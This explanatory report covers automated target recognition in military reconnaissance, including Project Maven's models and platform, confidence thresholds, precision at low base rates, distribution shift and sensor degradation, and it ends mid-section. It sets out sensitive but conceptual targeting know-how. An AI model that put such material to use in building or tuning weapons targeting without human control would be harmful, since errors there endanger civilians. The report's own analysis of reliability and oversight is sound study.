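# Automated analysis of military reconnaissance data at sea, in the air and on land: reliability and human control

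## What does automated analysis do in military reconnaissance?

Reconnaissance means collecting and interpreting information about an opponent, an area or an activity through observation and sensors. For most of its history, people did all the interpreting. They studied aerial photographs under magnifiers, listened to sonar through headphones and, more recently, watched drone video on screens. Software now does the initial analysis of much of this material. The main technique is automatic target recognition, in which software finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns each one to a class, such as "truck", "fighter aircraft" or "oil tanker".

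Armed forces turned to automated analysis mainly because they collect far more data than people can look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded video around the clock, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

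The best-documented response to this backlog is Project Maven, a US programme that began in April 2017. The Department of Defense's founding memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), assigned a new team to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to organise data labelling, obtain algorithms for "object detection, classification, and alerts", and fit them into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, set out the first goals in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The algorithms would cover 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

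### From sensor to decision

Suppose a drone flies along a road filming video, and a truck-mounted missile launcher stands among roadside trees. The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, and the drone compresses the video and sends it by radio to a ground station. Compression and transmission both discard or damage some detail, so the analysis starts from slightly poorer video than the camera recorded.

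The next step is detection, in which software searches each frame for regions that probably contain an object and draws a rectangle around each. Classification then assigns the content of the rectangle to a class, here "missile launcher". Many current models do both in a single pass. Older designs kept the two steps separate, and the distinction still helps to locate errors. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical design for radar images, which Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, proposed in 1993. A fast prescreening stage removes background that obviously holds no target. A slower discrimination stage then removes regions where natural clutter caused a false alarm. Finally, a classification stage assigns each remaining region a category and sometimes the exact model, for example a Boeing 737 rather than an Airbus A330.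 Most researchers now use "detection" for the first two stages together.

A single frame shows where a vehicle is at one moment. Tracking links the detections in successive frames into a path. To follow a launcher, for example, the software uses its last position and speed to predict where it should be in the next frame, looks for a detection near that point, and corrects the estimate. Matching is harder when the launcher drives under a bridge or a similar truck passes close by, and a wrong match attaches the launcher's label to the truck.

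Other people need the track's location on a map to use it. The Maven team first sent an algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017, to analyze video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the team paired the algorithm with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculates an object's coordinates and displays its location.

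Once detections have coordinates, software can combine them with data from other sources, which is called fusion. Suppose the drone locates the launcher with a typical error of 20 metres, and a radar satellite locates it with a typical error of 10 metres. A standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error, giving the radar position a weight of 80 percent and the drone position 20 percent. The combined position has a typical error of about 9 metres, smaller than that of either sensor alone. This calculation holds only if the two errors are independent and both sensors observed the same vehicle. If they observed two vehicles 60 metres apart, the formula returns a position on the empty ground between them, still with a stated error of about 9 metres.

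An analyst then looks at the marked image and accepts, corrects or rejects the label. The analyst writes or approves a report, and a commander decides whether to look again with another sensor, move friendly troops, strike or do nothing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this sequence in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped to develop Maven's software in the Scarlet Dragon series of exercises. The software highlights images for intelligence analysts, then passes their request to the people who choose targets, on to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage.

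The effect of an error depends on where in this chain it arises. If the detector misses a launcher, the launcher has no track, map symbol or line in the report, so nobody later in the chain has anything to question. An analyst at least sees a false detection, but it has the same kind of box and label as a true one.

### What the sensors record

Each sensor measures a physical quantity or receives a broadcast, and software or a person must infer from that data what is there, such as a missile launcher.

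| Sensor | What it records | What it shows well | What it shows poorly or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electro-optical camera | Visible light | Shape, colour, markings, fine detail | Scenes in darkness; anything beneath cloud, smoke or dense foliage |
| Infrared camera | Heat radiation | People, running engines and recently used vehicles, by day or night | Colour and painted markings; objects as warm as their background; anything beneath thick cloud |
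| Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) | Echoes of the radar's own radio pulses | Ships, vehicles and structures, at night and through cloud | Colour and markings; moving objects, which blur or appear in the wrong place |
| Sonar | Sound in water | Submarines, mines and the noise of propellers and machinery | Fine shape at long range; objects in zones that sound does not reach |
| Automatic Identification System (AIS) | Ships' own radio broadcasts | Declared identity, position and course over wide areas | Ships that do not transmit; whether the broadcast is true |
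| Acoustic ground sensors | Sound in air | Gunfire, engines and drones, often with a direction | Quiet objects; sources that wind or other noise drowns out |
| Seismic ground sensors | Vibration in the soil | Footsteps and vehicles close by | The owner and exact type of a vehicle; activity beyond a short range |

Because each sensor has gaps, armed forces rarely rely on only one. The Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24's *Спутниковая разведка за 15 минут* reports that Ukrainian units can order optical satellite images from the front and receive them in about 15 minutes. But the images depend on cloud cover and daylight, and a satellite cannot stay above one spot, so they supplement drones and ground observation. Ukraine's intelligence services also use radar images from the Finnish company ICEYE.

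Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images look like photographs but record radar echoes. The radar sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes received along its path, which produces an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Metal corners and edges return strong echoes and look bright, while a flat wet road reflects the pulse away and looks black. Turning a vehicle by a few degrees can considerably change its pattern of bright points. The images also have speckle, a graininess caused by interfering echoes, and layover, in which the top of a tall object appears to lean towards the radar because its echo arrives before the echo from the base. Zhou and colleagues give the differences between radar scattering and optical appearance as a main reason for developing dedicated software, since ordinary computer vision methods do not always work on SAR images without adaptation.

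Active sonar emits a pulse and times the echo, while passive sonar only listens and so does not reveal the listener's position. Unlike the other sources listed, AIS gives information supplied by the ship's own crew and equipment, which another sensor may or may not confirm.

### Training, confidence scores and thresholds

A modern detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on example images instead of writing rules for what a launcher looks like. People first draw a box around each object in the images and name its class. A training program then feeds the images to the network, compares the network's boxes and classes with the human labels, and computes a single number, the loss, that is large when they disagree. The program changes the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over the whole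 collection many times. Engineers then test the network on labelled images not used in training. They commonly count a detection as correct if its class matches and its box overlaps the hand-drawn one enough, often by at least half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

Labelling is slow, and it made up much of the work in Maven's first months. Cukor described a large group of analysts and engineers cleaning up the military's own data, with a commercial labelling company providing services on both unclassified and classified networks. The neural network learns what counts as a launcher only from these labels. If the people who drew the boxes regularly mistook a fuel truck for a launcher, the trained network will do the same, and the mistake will count as correct in a test labelled by the same people.

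The network gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.87 for "missile launcher" means that, by the network's internal measure, the image resembles the launchers in the training data more closely than an image with a score of 0.40 does. The score can be read as an 87 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked that about 87 percent of detections with that score are correct. Engineers call this match between scores and actual accuracy "calibration".

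An operator or engineer sets a threshold, and the software displays only detections that score above it. A low threshold shows faint and half-hidden launchers, along with many rocks, sheds and lorries. Raising it removes most of the rocks but also some launchers. Changing the threshold does not make the network better at telling launchers from other objects. That requires better training data, a better model or a better sensor.

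### Precision, recall and rare objects

Two ratios describe the result of a given threshold. Recall is the share of the objects really present that the system finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct:

Recall = true detections ÷ (true detections + missed objects)

Precision = true detections ÷ (true detections + false detections)

The false-alarm rate, in the form used here, is the share of empty images in which the software wrongly reports an object.

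A detector can have high recall and a low false-alarm rate but still have low precision when the object is rare, as most objects of military interest are. For example, a satellite picture of a large region might be divided into 1,000,000 square tiles, of which 100 contain a missile launcher. A detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent finds 90 of the launchers, but it also marks about 1,000 of the 999,900 empty tiles. The analyst receives about 1,090 marked tiles, so precision, the share of marked tiles that contain a launcher, is 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8 percent.

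The detector itself has not failed here. The false alarms come from the sheer number of empty tiles. If *p* is the share of tiles that hold a launcher, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

Precision = *r* × *p* ÷ (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

For rare objects, false detections outnumber true ones whenever *f* is larger than *p*. If 10,000 of the million tiles had held launchers, the same detector would have reached a precision of about 90 percent. A test on images in which one tile in a hundred contains a launcher can therefore describe the software accurately and still give a badly misleading forecast of what analysts will see in the field.

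The threshold offers a way to trade one problem for the other. The figures below are invented, but typical of the pattern.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 1% | 97 | 3 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 30 | about 100 | about 41% |

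The best threshold depends on the use. A search for launchers that could fire at a city may justify the low threshold and the many analysts it requires. A unit with two analysts and an hour to spare could not check 10,000 false detections. At the middle threshold, the software cuts the number of tiles people look at from a million to about 1,090. The ten launchers it misses are in the other 998,910 tiles, which probably nobody will open.

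Accuracy, the share of all tiles judged correctly, does not show how much a detector misses or how often it raises a false alarm. The detector in the example is 99.9 percent accurate, but a program that never marked anything would be 99.99 percent accurate even though it would find nothing. The same limitation applies to the early report, repeated by Trajectory Magazine, that Maven's algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with an accuracy of about 80 percent.

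### Maven's models and Maven's platform

Google was an early technology partner of Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir, a data integration company, became the main industrial partner soon afterwards. The programme then grew in two directions, which people often treat as one under the name "Maven".

The recognition models, which CSIS calls Maven ATR, are trained networks that find and label objects in satellite images, drone video and radar data. The Maven Smart System is a software platform that combines the output of these models with data from many other sources on a shared map and lets people act on it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that a yellow outline on the screen surrounds a potential target, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A user can select a detection,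 compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, time and fuel, and order a strike from the same interface. In 2017 Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". In 2026 people still approve the strikes, but the software proposes both the targets and the means of attacking them.

Different organisations have made and run the computer-vision models and the platform. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, handled production of the models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences. A March 2026 memorandum moved all oversight of the platform to that office. Probasco counted at least 21 companies that helped develop the software with the 18th Airborne Corps. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a CBS News interview (*Transcript*, 2026) that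 his company does not make AI models.

Recognition models and the platforms that display their detections fail in different ways. A model can mistake a school bus for a military truck. A platform can display a correct detection on an outdated map, show the same vehicle twice because two feeds reported it, or drop a feed without anyone noticing. Testing the models alone would not reveal the platform's faults, and a new platform would still display the models' errors.

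The platform has grown quickly. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The sources include drone video, SAR, ground-based radar, intercepted signals and documents. A May 2024 contract expanded the system from a prototype with a limited number of operators to thousands of users at five combatant commands, which are large US military headquarters, according to Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). In May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The following month the Marine Corps opened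 the platform to every command in the service, including the reserves.

Not all of Maven's 100,000 users are imagery analysts. Marines now file their routine situation reports through a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes further uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Many users therefore see the results of image analysis as symbols on a map, several steps removed from the original image.

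### Where language models enter

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added to the platform after the recognition models and work mainly on the output of earlier steps. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the geospatial agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer-vision models. They also let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, and they suggest possible courses of action. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays reporting by the BBC, says that during the war with Iran analysts reviewed satellite images and drone footage in Maven, and the data then went to language models that helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

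In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson reports that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. These numbers measure throughput, not how many of the targets were correctly identified. A language model that works from a list of detections has no independent view of the scene. If the list contains a shed labelled as a launcher, the summary may well report a launcher too, in a fluent sentence that omits the confidence score.

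The language models are also easier to replace than the rest, though doing so still takes some work. Anthropic's model Claude filled this role until 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's limits on using it for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department had stopped using Claude by October. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Sankar named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with models whose weights are public, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Replacing the language model can change the summaries and suggestions that analysts receive, even when the sensors and recognition models stay the same.

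### Systems in other countries

NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. Ukraine has built Delta, which puts drone video, satellite images and reports from units on a shared map. Israel's armed forces use the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose buildings and other structures as targets. France has developed Artemis.IA to analyse large volumes of military data, and Britain has tested Asgard, a network that links sensors to weapons. China publishes little about what its forces have in service, but its military universities are active in the research. Zhou and his co-authors, for example, work mostly at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha.

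### Reliability, governability and three sources of trouble

Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required under stated conditions. Governability is people's ability to monitor a system, detect unintended behaviour, and correct, disengage or deactivate it. A detector that is reliable in the desert would be ungovernable if its users could not tell that it had stopped working in the mountains. Users could still govern an unreliable detector if they noticed its errors and switched it off.

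The words "under stated conditions" matter because conditions in war rarely stay as stated. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. For example, the launcher that stood on sand in the training images now stands in a snowy forest. This shift can occur even when the picture is perfectly sharp. Degraded input is data that has lost detail the network needs because of rain, a dirty lens, heavy compression or a broken radio link, even if the scene is familiar. Deception occurs when an opponent hides the launcher under a net, puts an inflatable copy in the next field or alters the data on its way to the analyst. Researchers call such altered data or scenes adversarial input.

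A single change can cause more than one of these problems. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco that an algorithm's performance declined as the weather shifted, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. Snow on the ground changes the scene, and the remedy is to train the algorithm on images of winter landscapes. Falling snow degrades the image itself, which calls for a different sensor. Zhou and colleagues group jamming and adversarial changes with noise and obstruction under the heading of robustness. That makes sense for an engineer with a list of disturbances to test, but opponents, unlike snow, adapt to the software and will reuse a camouflage net that works against it.

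## Why does accuracy fall when the place, season or sensor changes?

A detector trained on desert images may miss a missile launcher in the snow, even in a sharp photograph. This difference between the training images and new ones, called distribution shift, can come from a new region or season, or from a camera pointed down at a steeper angle.

### What a model learns from its training images

Training adjusts a network to match the human labels, so any image feature that helps predict the label will reduce the loss, even if it is not part of the object. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. Suppose a training set holds 500 images of launchers and 500 of ordinary lorries. Most of the launcher images come from a desert test range, so 475 of them show sand, while only 25 of the lorry images do. A network that answered "launcher" whenever it found sand, and "lorry" otherwise, would be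 right on 950 of the 1,000 images without using the shape of any vehicle. Learning to recognise the launcher's axles and erector arm would then reduce the loss only a little further. In a forest without sand, this network would label every launcher as a lorry.

Real networks seldom depend on a single feature. They combine shape, shadow, texture and background, and engineers find it hard to tell from a network's inputs and outputs which matters most. Background can be a useful clue, since heavy launchers tend to stay on firm ground near roads, and human analysts use that knowledge too. Relying on it reduces accuracy when the link between background and object changes.

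Accuracy fell when the US military took Project Maven's models from the Middle East and Afghanistan to the Philippines. The journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the objects there were different and the background was largely green. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, the models' success rate dropped from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent when people walked in front of thick jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

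A change in viewing angle also reduces accuracy. From the side, a truck-mounted launcher has visible wheels, a cab and a long tube, but from directly above it looks like little more than a rectangle. If every training image shows the launcher from the side, the network gets no training in recognizing it from above.

Sensors leave their own traces in an image, such as the size of the pixels, a faint noise pattern or the sharpening applied by the camera's software. If one satellite supplied all the images of launchers and another supplied all the images of lorries, a network could separate the two classes by these traces alone. It would score well on test images collected the same way, but its accuracy would fall on images from a third satellite.

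### Changes in appearance, frequency and meaning

Statisticians distinguish shifts by what changes between training and use.

| What changes | Technical name | Example | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appearance of the images; the correct label for any given image stays the same | Covariate shift | Launchers stand on snow instead of sand | The model misses objects or confuses classes |
| How common each class is; each class looks the same as before | Label shift | Launchers are in 1 of 10,000 tiles instead of 1 of 100 | Recall and false-alarm rate hold, but precision falls |
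| The correct label for a given image | Concept shift | Analysts stop counting a burnt-out tank as a tank | Answers that were correct in training become wrong |

A change in frequency also distorts confidence scores. Suppose developers trained a network on images of which half showed launchers, and its scores were well calibrated on such images. A score of 0.87 then corresponds to odds of 0.87 ÷ 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. To convert these odds to a place where launchers are rarer, an engineer uses

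Odds in use = odds from the score × [*u* ÷ (1 − *u*)] ÷ [*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)]

where *t* is the share of launcher images in training and *u* the share in use. With *t* at one half and *u* at one in a hundred, the odds fall to about 0.07 to 1, which is a probability of 6 percent. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires someone to know how common launchers are in the area, and that is often what the reconnaissance is supposed to find out.

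Changes in what a label needs to mean are harder to spot because the images may look familiar. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine, Maven's models could not distinguish intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage. Wrecks look different from intact tanks, but the task had also changed from detecting tanks to judging whether they could still fight. More pictures of wrecks will not help if people keep labelling them "tank". Maven had trouble keeping labels consistent from the start. Its first labellers were volunteers from the military services, and some became so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images.

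### Why a low error in testing guarantees little

Write *f* for the model, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and ℓ for the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The expected error is the average loss over all images of a given kind:

R_train(*f*) = average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the training distribution

R_use(*f*) = average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over the distribution in use

Both lines have the same model and loss, but the weight given to each kind of image differs between them. Training reduces only R_train.

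For example, let a detector err on 5 percent of images with bare ground and 70 percent of images with snow. Snow appears in 5 percent of the training images, but in 90 percent of the images that arrive during a winter campaign:

R_train = 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 70% ≈ 8%

R_use = 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 70% ≈ 64%

The error rises eightfold although the detector is unchanged. If the training data had contained no snow, R_train would have been 5 percent whether the detector failed on 70 percent of snowy images or on all of them. A test set drawn from the same collection would also have given 5 percent.

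Theory can put an upper limit on the damage. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive one for models trained in the ordinary way:

Excess error in use ≤ *L* × *d* + *C*

The excess error is the gap between the model's expected loss in the new environment and the lowest loss achievable there. The distance *d* is the smallest average movement that would make the training examples match the examples in use. *L* limits how fast the loss can rise as an example moves, and *C* collects terms such as the error from having a finite training sample. A large distance allows a large error but does not guarantee one. Li and colleagues also construct a case in which the error grows in proportion to *d*, so no better analysis could remove that term for models in general.

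Engineers would need to know *d* to use the formula for a real detector, but they cannot measure it until they have data from the new place. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier result showing that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible when nothing is known about the coming shift beyond the training sample. Any method claimed to be robust therefore relies on some assumption about what will change.

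### The Air Force's missile test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well with slanted views from one sensor, which searched for a single surface-to-surface missile. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it reported about 90 percent confidence.

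A user who trusted those scores would expect about 10 errors in 100 answers but would get 75. The scores did not reveal the errors because a network computes its score from the same learned features as the label. If those features respond strongly to the wrong thing, the score is high and the label is wrong.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in the test, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy. Simpson also did not say whether 25 percent was the share of detections that were correct or the share of missiles that the program found. His account is a general's summary of one experiment, so it is better evidence that such a collapse can happen than of how often it does.

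Simpson and Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One quoted, both blamed the training data. Cummings attributed this brittleness to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can collect more street images by sending out more cars, but an air force that wants near-vertical pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles has to wait until one is in the open under the right sensor.

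### Maven's accuracy figures

The oldest published figures for Maven come from its trials in December 2017. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). UAS Vision, a drone news site, reported that the team had updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the updates were necessary because the team had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, but the trial area had more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the videos.

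Officials said the trials took place at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. In her book, Manson writes that Maven was first deployed at Baladogle in Somalia, as she told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Her account of the early results is also less favorable. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's detections in this period were incorrect.

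These figures may be compatible, because "correct 80 percent of the time" can mean several things. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software labels 80 of them correctly but also marks 100 bushes as vehicles. It has identified 80 percent of the vehicles, but only 80 of its 180 detections, or 44 percent, are right. The early algorithms did produce false alarms. According to *Point, click, destroy*, they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings.

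The next widely quoted figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson on the 18th Airborne Corps' use of Maven. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises the article's opening scene, a 2020 exercise in which the software proposed a decommissioned tank as a target and soldiers confirmed it. Bloomberg reported that the corps' human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a later summary of the article, applies both figures to "objects" in general, which makes them sound broader than they were.

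The often repeated claim that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow comes from the same Bloomberg article, where it refers to recognizing tanks. Manson has since described a similar drop in Ukraine in 2022, with detection scores of 10 to 30 percent. Both accounts come from one journalist's interviews, so the second does not independently confirm the snow figure.

Comparing software with human analysts is fair only if both worked on the same images, and the time allowed matters too. Maven's team struggled for years to test its algorithms, partly because it had no baseline for human performance, Manson told The Wire China. Team members also argued that this was the wrong comparison, because the software could search areas too large for any group of people to cover, leaving people to check the results. On that view, a recall of 60 percent over a whole province may be more useful than 84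 percent over the few images that analysts have time to open.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy figure. CSIS's 2026 explainer describes dramatic improvement, but its numbers concern speed and staffing. For example, about 20 people using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate, but this lack of evidence does not show that today's models are poor.

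*Point, click, destroy* gives one of the few later figures. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, searching an area of 20 by 20 kilometres would produce 4,000 false detections. The 60 percent figure is nearly three years old and the software has changed a great deal since, so that figure is best read as a historical result.

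### Radar images and the MSTAR dataset

Researchers outside the armed forces can study the same problem on public data. For radar, the standard collection is MSTAR, a US set of synthetic aperture radar images of military vehicles from the mid-1990s. According to the survey by Zhou and colleagues, it contains 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, taken from an aircraft at 0.3-metre resolution. Each image is a small square containing one vehicle that someone has already found, so MSTAR tests only classification.

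Researchers distinguish standard operating conditions, in which training and test images are closely alike, from extended operating conditions, in which they differ in an important way. In the usual standard test, the radar points 17 degrees below the horizontal for the training images and 15 degrees below for the test images. Recent methods score so high on this test that Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark as close to saturation. Performance often declines under extended conditions, such as a different angle, vehicle configuration or sensor setting.

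Some geometry shows how mild the standard test is. A vehicle blocks the radar beam and casts a shadow, which helps to reveal its outline. On flat ground,

Shadow length = height of the vehicle ÷ tan(angle below the horizontal)

A vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow of 8.2 metres at 17 degrees and 9.3 metres at 15 degrees. At 30 degrees, a common choice for extended tests, the shadow is 4.3 metres long, about half its length in the training images.

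The bright points in the image also change, because a right angle between turret and hull can reflect the pulse strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Turning the turret or adding a camouflage net has a similar effect. As a result, according to Zhou and colleagues, images of the same vehicle type become less alike and images of different types become harder to tell apart.

They also suspect that models rely on correlations that hold only within one dataset. The ground around the vehicle is a likely source of such correlations. At MSTAR's resolution, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers less than 5 percent of even the smallest images, and most of the rest is grass or soil. If one vehicle type stood on rougher ground than another, and the test images came from the same sites, a network could use the roughness to tell the types apart.

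A high score under standard conditions does not show whether a network recognises the vehicle or the ground around it. Researchers can test this by masking the vehicle and its shadow and having the network name the vehicle from the ground alone. With ten equally common types, guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, so a score well above that would have to come from the ground. Researchers can also paste the vehicle onto different ground and see whether the answer changes. A network that passes both checks may still fail at a new angle.

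### Test images that resemble the training images

Drone video makes this weakness more severe, because successive frames are nearly identical. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, examined VisDrone, a widely used public collection of 10,209 images from 288 drone video sequences over 14 cities. Engineers commonly split such collections at random into training and test sets. If 80 percent of the frames go into the training set, a test frame from the middle of a sequence has a 96 percent chance that at least one of its two neighbours is in the training set (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). The network has then seen almost the same street in the same light, so it can score well by memorising the scene.

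To measure the overlap, Patil and colleagues used a separate network to turn every image into a list of numbers that summarises its content. They counted a test image as a near-duplicate if the similarity between its list and that of any training image was above 0.95, where 1 means identical. They then split the data again, keeping all frames from one video together, grouping visually similar videos into clusters, and assigning each whole cluster to either training or testing. This cut the overlap by 98.5 percent.

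That percentage describes the shared images, and test scores can fall by much less or much more. The remedy requires no new data and works to some extent without location records. On a collection of wheat photographs from around the world, the clusters largely matched the true regions, although the method had no geographic information. For a military detector, a stricter version would hold back an entire region or season and test only on that.

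Even with a clean split between training and test data, an average score can hide failures. Patil and colleagues warn that rare conditions, such as people in poor light, may barely appear in a test set, so a model can fail on them systematically and still score well overall. Reporting results separately for each condition would expose these failures.

### How far retraining, synthetic data and larger models help

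Retraining on local images has the best record in the field. According to Manson in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The US military gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had companies such as Microsoft and Amazon retrain the models overnight. Detection scores, which had dropped to between 10 and 30 percent, then began to recover, though Manson gives no final value. By May, according to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians.

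The computing may take one night, but collecting and labelling the images takes longer. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. If each takes a minute to label, 20 people would need a full working day, and they cannot start until the images exist. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. In the first days of a war, when commanders most want speed, a model may have no local examples.

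Retraining can also replace one shortcut with another. A model trained on images of tanks in columns on roads might do worse on tanks scattered among trees, and one retrained only on snow scenes may become less accurate on sand. Engineers can guard against this by keeping the older images in the training set and testing the new version in both the old and new conditions.

Synthetic data can help developers prepare for an opponent's equipment before it appears. For radar, engineers build a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle and calculate the echoes it would return from any angle. One public set, SARSIM, holds 21,168 such images of 14 vehicle types. In principle, these images fill the kind of gap that the Air Force test exposed. But simulations usually simplify mud, dents, open hatches and vegetation, and a network can learn the simulator's artefacts just as it learns those of a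 sensor. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated images partly relieve the shortage of data, but that their differences from measured images often limit direct use.

To build larger pretrained models, developers first train a network on a huge general collection and then adapt it to military objects, which takes fewer labelled examples. Many radar models begin with ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, but these contain no information about radar echoes, so the learned features may transfer poorly to new targets or sensors. Researchers have therefore begun to pretrain on radar images and to build larger collections. ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese dataset from 2026, has 194,324 images of 40 vehicle types in two radar bands, about 13 times as many images as MSTAR. Zhou and colleagues still list weak generalisation to new conditions among the field's open problems.

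Other researchers change the training procedure. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case among all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. Li and colleagues show that a small distance may leave out the conditions that actually occur, while a large one makes the model so cautious that it performs worse than necessary in ordinary conditions. The method works best when planners know roughly how large the shift will be. If they know its direction but badly underestimate its size, as with a winter that turns out harsher than expected, a related method that limits how fast losses grow with distance can do better. Li and colleagues tested both methods on problems of stock and demand, so their results remain theoretical for image recognition.

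Patil and colleagues applied a milder version to images. After each phase of training, their program raises the share of examples from the groups on which the model does worst. In the final phase, it returns to equal sampling because strong reweighting can harm precision on common cases. They report consistent improvement on drone scenes, wheat and blood cells, but none of these tests involves an opponent's vehicles in an unfamiliar country.

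The US military has also tried to collect the right data before a war begins. In 2023 it started a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels and train models on them. It has since shown its most senior officer a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that even with that enormous collection, accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be".

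## What do poor weather, weak data links and failing sensors do to the results?

Retraining on local images helps little if the picture has lost the detail needed to tell a launcher from a lorry. Poor weather, darkness, a shaking camera and a weak radio link each remove that detail in a different way.

### How the information disappears

Thick cloud blocks visible and infrared light completely, so no processing can recover a vehicle beneath it from that image. Fog, smoke and dust usually let some light through. They scatter part of the vehicle's light away from the camera and scatter other light into it. A standard model, the Koschmieder equation, gives the brightness of each pixel:

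Recorded brightness = *J* × *t* + *A* × (1 − *t*)

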